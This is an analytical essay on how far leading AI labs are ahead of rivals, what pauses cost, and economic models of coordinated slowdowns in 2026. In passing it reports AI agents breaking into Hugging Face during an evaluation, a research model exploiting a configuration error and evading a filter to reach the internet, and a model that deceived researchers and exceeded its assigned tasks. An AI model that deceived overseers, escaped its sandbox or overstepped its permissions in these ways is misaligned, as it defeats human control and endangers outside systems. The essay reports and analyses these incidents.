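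In 2026 the company at the top of the ECI probably did not always have the best model. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and later restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to ordinary customers on 9 June, 105 days after that first use. For the last 47 of those days, GPT-5.5 Pro was the leading public model. The positions may have been reversed in August, when Fable 5 led the index and OpenAI had finished Astra but not released it.

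Anthropic's measurements show how far a company's best model can be ahead of the best one it sells to the general public. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7, which went on general sale nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was about one point above the trend. The gap between the two models is roughly four months of progress at the earlier pace. But Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's own index, so the jump may look large partly because of the tests Anthropic chose.

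In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos's hacking ability. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found less evidence of a practical gain in discovering them. The model's lead over a rival could be shorter than seven months, because the rival may also be ahead of trend. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. GPT-5.5 came out 58 days after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, and OpenAI must have had it for some time before releasing it. On those benchmarks, Anthropic's lead was therefore less than two months and may have been zero.

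METR's study of Anthropic offers the most detailed look at unreleased models. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists scores from the study's appendix on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Model 4, METR's name for a model Anthropic trained in September and October 2026, scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 scored no more than 169 on Epoch AI's own index, so the two scales aren't interchangeable. The 4.1-point gap between Model 4 and Opus 5.5 equals 1.7 months of progress at 29 points a year, or 3.3 months at 15. Model 4 may be an early version of the models Anthropic launched on 9 November. If so, Anthropic held this advantage privately for only weeks.

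Two other internal models were closer to what Anthropic had released. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that they shared dates on METR's chart with public models and that their scores differed from those models' by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay took the internal and public models to be different versions of the same underlying models. These gaps are small, but they affect the estimated trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. When the internal models are included, the faster growth appears to have continued.

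Measuring a lead requires evidence from both labs, and this evidence comes from only one. An outside group could measure the lead directly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that in the spring METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its more detailed autumn study covered only Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, Anthropic knew of methods in October 2026 that it believed some rivals had not yet found, but this doesn't show how many months of lead those methods provided.

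## What happens when one lab holds back

A lab that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind. How long depends on what it stops doing and how fast its rivals advance meanwhile. Anthropic and OpenAI each held something back in 2026, and those episodes offer limited evidence.

### Delaying, pausing and diverting

A lab that delays a release keeps training its next model. It gives up sales and publicity, but its lead doesn't shrink, because the lead includes unreleased models. The lead may grow, since rivals can't distil a model they can't use. The delay protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but it does little about dangers inside the company. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

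A lab that pauses training stops improving its best model, so its rivals gain on it. But the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, warns that a company under a training ban could still stockpile data for later runs and keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Such a company would fall less far behind than the length of its pause suggests.

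Moving compute to safety research slows progress without stopping it. In the project's example, companies must spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for building better models. Much research serves both safety and capability, so a regulator would struggle to check the 25%. The project would therefore make companies publish the safety work, so that a company using that compute to improve its models would be sharing the improvements with its rivals.

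### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is $L$ months ahead and stops completely. Its rival continues at speed $v$, where 1 is the rival's normal pace. After $t$ months the rival has made $vt$ months of progress, so it draws level when $vt = L$, or

$$t = \frac{L}{v}$$

A lab that is two months ahead can pause for two months before its rival catches up if the rival works independently ($v = 1$). If half of the rival's pace comes from following the leader, $v$ falls to 0.5 and the pause can last four months.

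| Lead | $v = 1$ | $v = 0.67$ | $v = 0.5$ | $v = 0.33$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.5 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. Those figures, which are the group's judgments rather than measurements, imply a $v$ between 0.33 and 0.67.

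A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. Let $f$ be the fraction of its normal speed that it keeps, and $c$ the share of the rival's pace that comes from following. The rival then moves at $(1-c) + cf$, and the gap closes at the difference between the two speeds, $(1-c)(1-f)$. The lead lasts

$$\frac{L}{(1-c)(1-f)}$$

months. With a two-month lead and both fractions at one half, that is eight months. But eight months at half speed delay the next capability by four months, the same as a full stop for four months. Going slowly spreads the delay out without adding to it.

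The explanations for release clusters give a lab some evidence about $v$ and $L$. If labs share a frontier, $L$ is small and $v$ is close to 1, because new chips and published ideas keep arriving whether or not the leader is working. This is the worst case for a lab that pauses alone. If rivals copy, $v$ is lower, and $L$ is at least the time it takes to study a model and train an imitation. If the clusters are due to chance, they give no information about $L$, but this explanation fits best with independent labs and a $v$ near 1. Strategic timing implies nothing about $v$, but it makes release dates a bad measure of $L$, because companies can shift the interval between two launches by nearly seven weeks, most of a two-month lead.

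The formula treats $v$ as constant, which is least realistic for copying. A follower can move at nearly full speed while it still has the leader's released work to absorb, then slow sharply when that work runs out. The leader would lose most of its lead quickly but might never fall behind.

A rival may also speed up. In the race models of Harris and Vickers, effort rises as the gap narrows, so a follower that had eased off would work harder once the leader stopped, and $v$ could exceed 1. The lead also depends on security. The AI Futures Project points out that if China can steal American models soon after companies build them, racing ahead gains little, and a pause spent improving security could lengthen the lead.

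### Four cases from 2026

| What the lab held back | When | Main releases by rivals in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general sale of Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April to 9 June (63 days) | GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, between July and 18 August | Claude Opus 5, if the pause had begun by 24 July |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 25 September to 23 October (28 days) | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
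| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled on 28 September, with GPT-6.2 Astra following on 17 November (50 days) | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, and pledged up to \$100 million of free usage. It continued training and ordinary sales, and released the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later. In June, it released Fable 5 to everyone with added safeguards.

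GPT-5.5 Pro spent 47 days at the top of the ECI, a place that Mythos Preview might have held if Anthropic had not restricted it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many sales the company lost. But Anthropic also did not have to find enough chips to serve a large model to all its customers, so it may have lost little overall.

The Mythos case does provide evidence about $v$. OpenAI couldn't distil Mythos Preview because it couldn't use the model, yet GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced the restriction and matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI evidently didn't need to follow Anthropic's model to keep up, at least in cybersecurity.

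OpenAI's restraint that summer went further, affecting research as well as sales. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) added that the company had moved resources towards safety.

The fullest account of a lab holding back is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then resumed each kind of work once it was secure. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. As of 18 August, it was still holding back its largest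 planned reinforcement-learning run, and a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave a figure for only one cost. Its new monitoring, which checks what models do during training and testing, uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. The compute behind frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so a lab that needs 1.2 times as much for the same work falls behind by

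$$\frac{\ln 1.2}{\ln 5} \approx 0.11 \text{ years}$$

or about six weeks. That is an upper estimate, because only part of a lab's compute goes to monitored work. The loss also happens only once, unlike the ground a lab loses in a pause, which grows with every month.

The September pause was OpenAI's second in three months. Condon (2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press) reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the cause was a research model that had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

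北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese business report, says that on 20 September the model got past a weak filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the models with tools, but left ChatGPT and other public services running. OpenAI decided to abandon the training run and start a new one, so it lost the compute it had already used as well as the time.

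OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, after tightening security and barring internet access. It had kept releasing models during the pause. GPT-6.1 Sol came out four days after the company announced the pause, presumably because its training was already complete. Someone who followed only launches wouldn't have noticed the pause.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it after the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The company had expected a major improvement in working without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a new flagship. At the frontier's recent pace of 19 ECI points a year, that delay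 equals about 1 to 2.5 points of progress. It also allowed Claude Fable 5.2 to take first place on 9 November. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (AP, 2026) described the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures caught up.

None of OpenAI's pauses gives a usable estimate of what a lab loses by stopping. A lab that made no progress for four weeks would lose about 1.5 ECI points, which is less than the uncertainty of about two points either way in comparing two leading models. Rivals released new models during those weeks, but had started training them earlier, so the releases don't show how fast rivals moved once OpenAI stopped. OpenAI may also have lost less than four weeks of progress. If the leaked billing record is genuine, a customer was using GPT-6.2 Astra within ten days of the announcement that training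 had resumed, so much of that model's training had probably taken place before the pause or continued through it.

北京商报 also reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training after safety incidents of its own. Other outlets have not confirmed the report, which also misdates an August OpenAI statement to September. If it is right, the lab that should serve as the comparison was also slowing down at about the same time.

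### Policies that depend on a lead

Both companies had written rules about when to hold back. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release, which is why Astra's possible Critical rating slowed research as well as the launch. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

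The framework also has a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous capability protects people less once it is available elsewhere. OpenAI didn't publicly invoke the clause in the 2026 cases, although GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had shown that strong hacking ability wasn't unique to Astra.

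Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with a commitment to delay development if Anthropic believes both that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic published this version on 24 February 2026, the day its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview.

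Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It also wrote that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped in 2023.

Chris Painter, who leads policy work at METR, told TIME that he understood the change but took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

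If rivals are level ($L = 0$) and independent, one lab's pause doesn't delay the next capability, because a rival reaches it on schedule. This supports Kaplan's argument. The argument is weaker if rivals partly follow the labs at the front, because a pause by one leading lab then slows the others too.

A pause also reduces a lab's own accidents, which is a further objection to Kaplan's argument. His argument fits dangers that some lab will create anyway, such as the public release of a model that can hack. It fits less well when the danger is a particular lab's agents escaping from its systems. When OpenAI paused in September, Anthropic's best public model was about as capable as OpenAI's. The pause removed the danger from OpenAI's own training runs for four weeks, regardless of what Anthropic did.

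In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, and danger peaks when two teams are nearly tied. Anthropic's conditional promise similarly requires a delay when Anthropic is well ahead but not when the race is close, which is when the model predicts the most danger. If every lab adopted the same rule and none thought itself well ahead, none would pause, even if they would all rather slow down together.

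By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted more restraint than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which was to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. He wrote that limiting the pace itself required coordination among companies and then countries, because one lab's restraint achieves less than a common rule.

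### How a lab could know it is ahead

A lab knows its own best model but sees only its rivals' released ones, so it will tend to overestimate its lead. In 2026 OpenAI had Astra for at least 33 days before releasing it, and Anthropic took 105 days to bring a Mythos-class model to ordinary customers. Suppose a lab's internal model is four months ahead of a rival's best public model. If the rival also has an unreleased model that is 33 to 105 days newer than its public one, the lab's true lead is between two weeks and three months. If the rival's progress doesn't depend on the lab's, the longest the lab could pause without falling behind is also in that range.

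A lab that relied on the public ranking could be misled in the same way. Anthropic led the ECI in August 2026 while OpenAI was still developing Astra, which scored higher than both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 when it came out in September.

A lab that pauses until its rivals catch up can fall behind before it knows they have done so, because rivals may not release models as soon as they finish them. Suppose a lab with a two-month lead stops, and its rival works independently and releases each model a month after finishing it. The rival draws level after two months, but the paused lab sees the matching model only after three, when it is already a month behind.

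Outside evaluators such as METR, which had access to four companies' internal models in the spring, could compare those models better by testing them all on the same tasks. The permanent access that Amodei offered would make such comparisons easier if other labs agreed to it too. The comparison would still have an error of a few weeks to two months, as long as the leads that matter here.

Incentives also affect how a lab judges its own lead. Under Anthropic's policy, the company itself decides whether its lead is significant, and it doesn't have to delay if it finds that the lead is not. But its sales staff and investors would prefer it to find a significant lead. Neither pressure makes the estimate more accurate, and no outsider has the evidence to check it.

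### Planning around a deadline

Even a lab that knew its lead would have to decide how to use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, treats the lead as a fixed deadline. It considers a lab that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, under a ceiling. The lab must also reach every level of capability within a set number of months of when it would at full speed, because a rival could overtake it at any point along the way. The model doesn't include the rival itself.

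The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which going at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The deadline is 12 months, the project's estimate of how long the leading country could pause. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are much lower, at 5% to 10%, but the paper's thresholds don't change if the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk.

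Catastrophe has the hazard rate

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is the capability of the lab's best model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\dot F$ is how fast it is rising. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having such a model at all, which accumulates for as long as the lab runs it. The term with $k(F)$ is the danger of each step up to a stronger model. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 halves the hazard. A pause in development removes the danger of new steps, but the existing model stays dangerous while it runs.

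Without any safety knowledge, the lab's final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling of 0.049. To bring it under the ceiling, $S$ must reach $\ln 57$, or about 4.05. With all of the lab's compute on safety research, $S$ rises by at most 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month deadline. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep both promises. In practice its productivity would have to be higher than 57%, since the lab can't build anything while all its compute goes to safety research.

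Under the paper's own plan, the lab puts all its compute into safety research for the first year and doesn't improve its models. Its compute quadruples in that year, so it can then use an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to do the development it would have done at full speed. The rest goes to safety research. This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes, and at that level it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

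Leads between individual labs are much shorter than a year. The table applies the paper's formulas to the pauses of two and four months that a two-month lead allows. Productivity is relative to the value Gan assumes.

| Deadline | No plan works if productivity is below | Learning first works if productivity is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |

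With two months to spare, safety research would have to be 20% more productive than Gan assumes for the plan to succeed. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan took the assumed value from the AI Futures Project's guess about how much a slowdown would reduce risk.

The effect of a pause depends heavily on how the lab uses its chips. Safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual if research chips switch to safety work, but half as fast if all the chips serve customers. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause with the research chips on safety is most useful at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15%. Near the end, the existing model is already dangerous, so waiting can add more risk than the new knowledge removes.

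But a lab should use its lead later if safety research becomes more productive as models improve. If that productivity triples over the 18 months and half of what the lab learned on early models stops applying to later ones, the lab should wait until about the ninth month. Drawing on experience, Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that couldn't act in the world or deceive anyone, whereas they can learn a great deal from current models. A lab can use its lead only once, so it has to guess whether the lead would be more useful in a later month.

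The model assumes that the rival's schedule doesn't depend on the lab's, although a rival that learned of a year-long pause might speed up. It also leaves out money. In the plan that needs only 69% productivity, customers get no service for all 30 months, yet the lab's compute keeps doubling every six months. A real lab that stopped selling for that long could hardly pay for the new chips the plan depends on. Versions with a shorter learning phase keep some customers but need more productive safety research.

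## Models and proposals for slowing down together

In a coordinated slowdown, several labs or countries limit their pace under a common rule, so that careful labs don't fall behind careless ones. In late 2026 people in the industry were discussing a version they called "pacing the frontier", and within weeks economists had built models of it. The numbers in these models are mostly assumptions, but they help show what an agreement would depend on.

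### When rivals would choose to slow down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). The frontier is the capability level of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and its surrounding institutions, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed always advances faster than the threshold. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster has a hazard rate that can rise with the distance between them, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

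Before any disaster, firm $i$ earns

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability and $A_j$ its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and the rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, $\beta$.

In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$ above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at rate $\alpha-\beta$. If both keep to the threshold's speed, profits grow at only $g(\alpha-\beta)$, but the firms run no risk. Racing therefore adds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to growth but brings a hazard rate of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is smaller than this gain in growth, either firm does better by racing, and no promise to pace forever will hold.

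Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and knows that its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, it avoids the danger for as long as the rival stays behind, but its growth falls by $(1-g)\alpha$. If $\lambda$ is larger than that, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does, so a permanent race is no longer stable.

In a hypothetical example, $\alpha$ is 40% a year, $\beta$ is 30%, and safety advances half as fast as full-speed development. The two limits are then 5% and 20%.

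| Hazard rate above the threshold | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both race |
| 5% to 20% a year | Both race, or both pace |
| Above 20% a year | Both pace |

At a hazard rate of 10% and a discount rate of 20% a year, each firm is worth 6.7 years of its current profits if both pace and 5 years if both race. Both would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. The middle band is $(1-g)\beta$ wide, so it widens as each firm's progress does more harm to the other's profits. Labs that compete for the same customers are therefore the most likely to end up racing when both would prefer to pace.

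Firms in the middle band can sustain pacing if each paces as long as the other has done so and races forever after any breach. A firm that is only slightly ahead may also lose little by testing its rival's intentions. In one of the paper's worked cases, such a firm loses about 1.5% of its value if it slows down until its rival draws level and the rival then refuses to pace.

Timing also matters because models above the threshold stay dangerous while the firms wait for safety to catch up. With the 10% hazard rate, even two evenly matched firms prefer to keep racing if the frontier is more than about 14 months of full-speed development above the threshold. Waiting would then take more than 28 months, during which they would gain no growth and still run the risk.

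The firms in the model care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about other people's losses. On the other hand, nobody knows the real hazard rate, so two labs with different guesses could disagree about which band they are in, and the more optimistic one would race.

### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag. A new capability earns profits, creates risk, and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay $L$. A firm that breaks an agreement can therefore race for that long before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of $(1-g)L$, which the rival cannot win back because both firms now move at full speed.

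The table applies their formula to the invented example.

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 2.7 months |
| 6% a year | 5.3 months |
| 7% a year | 10.8 months |
| 10% a year | 28 months |

A lag of 105 days, as long as Anthropic's for its Mythos-class models, would break pacing at a hazard rate of 5.5% but not at 6%, so in the example hidden models undermine an agreement only when the case for it is already weak. But the AI market may move much faster than the example. If every rate were five times as high, each lag in the table would be a fifth as long, and 105 days would be too long for all but the last row.

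The model also fixes each company's lag, but real companies choose their own, so a lab that wanted to cheat could hold its AI models back for longer. The model assumes that risk begins only at deployment, which the Hugging Face break-in showed to be doubtful. If internal AI models are dangerous, a cheating lab faces the danger before it earns any extra profit, which makes cheating somewhat less attractive.

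### What a common rule could achieve

The economist Li Gan's model of a lab planning around a deadline left out rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three labs in the same setting, the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers.

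A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A lab that finishes $d$ months before a rival has $e^{0.075d}$ times the rival's odds of winning, which is 2.5 times for a 12-month lead and 1.16 times for a two-month lead.

Each lab has to decide whether one more month of delay is worth it. Delay lets safety knowledge build up, which lowers the total hazard by some amount $V$. A common rule that maximizes the labs' combined value accepts the month if $V$ is at least the discount rate, $r$, which is 0.25% a month. A lab deciding alone accepts it only if

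$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs, $\kappa$ is the 0.075 in the odds formula, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of total value, one half. The first term is larger than $r$ because each lab ignores the damage its speed does to the other labs. The second term is the chance of winning that the lab gives up by arriving later. For three labs the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, so a lab deciding alone would delay a month only if that removed at least 33 times as much hazard as the common rule requires.

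| Case | Share of compute on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% are the AI Futures Project judgments mentioned earlier. Gan assumed the 50% and then chose $\kappa$ so that racing labs would pick it. The model therefore can't show that labs race this fast, only how strong the contest must be if they do.

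The 69 months are not a forecast either. Labs in the model earn nothing from customers along the way and discount the future by only 3% a year, so they lose little by waiting. A research share of 0.06% is also not a halt, because compute doubles every six months, and after 69 months 0.06% of a lab's compute is more than its entire stock at the start.

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which factor is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If labs first take into account the damage they do to one another, removing the contest closes the remaining 39%. The contest and the disregard for that damage multiply each other's effects, so neither figure is right by itself. Both figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. With a 25% chance, they fall to 69% and 20%.

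More labs make the race faster and riskier. With the same settings, two labs would take 28 months and face a 53% risk, while four or five would take under 15 months and face an 81% risk.

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule for all labs. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

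Unexpectedly, sharing ideas can also slow labs down in the model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. A shared frontier, one of the explanations for release clusters, has a similar but weaker effect, because a lab gains less from hurrying if rivals will soon have the same methods. But real labs publish late and keep their best findings private, so some of the incentive to race remains.

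### How long an agreement could last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns from labs to two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower advances partly through its own research, at speed $a$, and partly by absorbing a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is $G$ when the leader halts, and $a$ stays constant, the follower catches up after

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right) \text{ months}$$

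The follower slows down as it runs out of progress to absorb from the leader, so if the leader halts, the follower takes longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. Gan takes the AI Futures Project's estimates as a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. These imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, though nobody has measured this figure directly.

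Now suppose both countries pause, and each can restart if it catches the other cheating. The capability gap stays the same, but both sides keep installing chips, so a secret program that starts later in the pause has more compute and catches up sooner. A follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it starts cheating after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7.

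Whether cheating pays depends on the stakes. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances without an answer gets 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.6. If the other side catches the cheat in time, it restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating is therefore unattractive if the chance of detection, $p$, satisfies

$$p \times 1.0 + (1-p) \times 3.2 \le 2.5$$

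or $p \ge 32\%$. Inspectors have to reach that 32% before the cheat catches up, so as the catch-up time shrinks, the countries need more inspection. Inspection costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding the race. In the main example, the cost passes that limit 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to the main example | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
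|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Restarting after an alarm takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also verify equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | It can't start |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

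Gan chose the payoffs and the inspection cost for illustration, so none of these dates predicts how long a treaty would last. The direction of each change is more reliable. A pause gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts, even when neither side has moved. The 32% is only enough to make cheating a bad bet, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

### Checking on a near-equal rival

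Release clusters suggest that the leading labs are close together. That should make it easier for them to agree on a common rule, because each would give up about as much by following it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to wait while the follower catches up, and a leader with a big enough advantage may refuse. Level firms don't have this dispute, but a short burst of secret work can put one of them ahead.

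Gan's arithmetic can be applied to two labs that are level, assuming that a secret lead of two months would be decisive and that the payoffs are the same as for countries. Cheating would be unprofitable even if inspectors took five months on average to find a secret training run, because they would still catch about a third of cheats within the two months. To keep the chance of successful cheating down to 10%, inspectors would have to find a run in 26 days on average.

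Release dates can't reliably reveal cheating in time. Judging by OpenAI's and Anthropic's lags between finishing and releasing models in 2026, a rival that watched only releases would learn of a secret model one to three and a half months after the cheating lab finished it, often after the two months were over. Launches also continued during OpenAI's September pause, and a lab could train in secret and release nothing. If companies time their releases to respond to rivals, release dates are even weaker evidence of when anyone trained a model. The ECI isn't precise enough to solve this problem.

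A rule that limited releases instead of training would be easy to check but could make matters worse, because labs would keep improving models that nobody outside could see, which would lengthen the hidden lag. Verifying restraint requires looking inside the labs, at their chips, training runs and unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators like METR for this, because a firm that reveals its internal progress early shortens the lag and makes its promise to pace more believable.

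### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic set out its conditions for a joint slowdown in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) summarizes them. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The agreement would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

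In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is the position of a firm in the middle band, which will pace if its rivals do and otherwise race. All labs can hold this position and keep racing, as with the conditional promise in Anthropic's policy. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would need.

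Amodei's September essay proposed two steps beyond Anthropic's own promise to admit outside evaluators. First, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where laws hindered this. Second, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wanted to act now partly because, after the Hugging Face break-in, he feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, all voiced support.

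On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises four layers of control: monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't mention speed.

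In Gan's model, such an accord would lower risk without slowing anyone down. If audits pushed every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would put all the rest of their compute into capability research. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4%. The model does not account for how well the audits would work. The audits could also provide the inspection that a later limit on speed would need.

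Agreeing on such a limit has been harder. In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The newsletter predicted that the company would find it difficult to pace the technology at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

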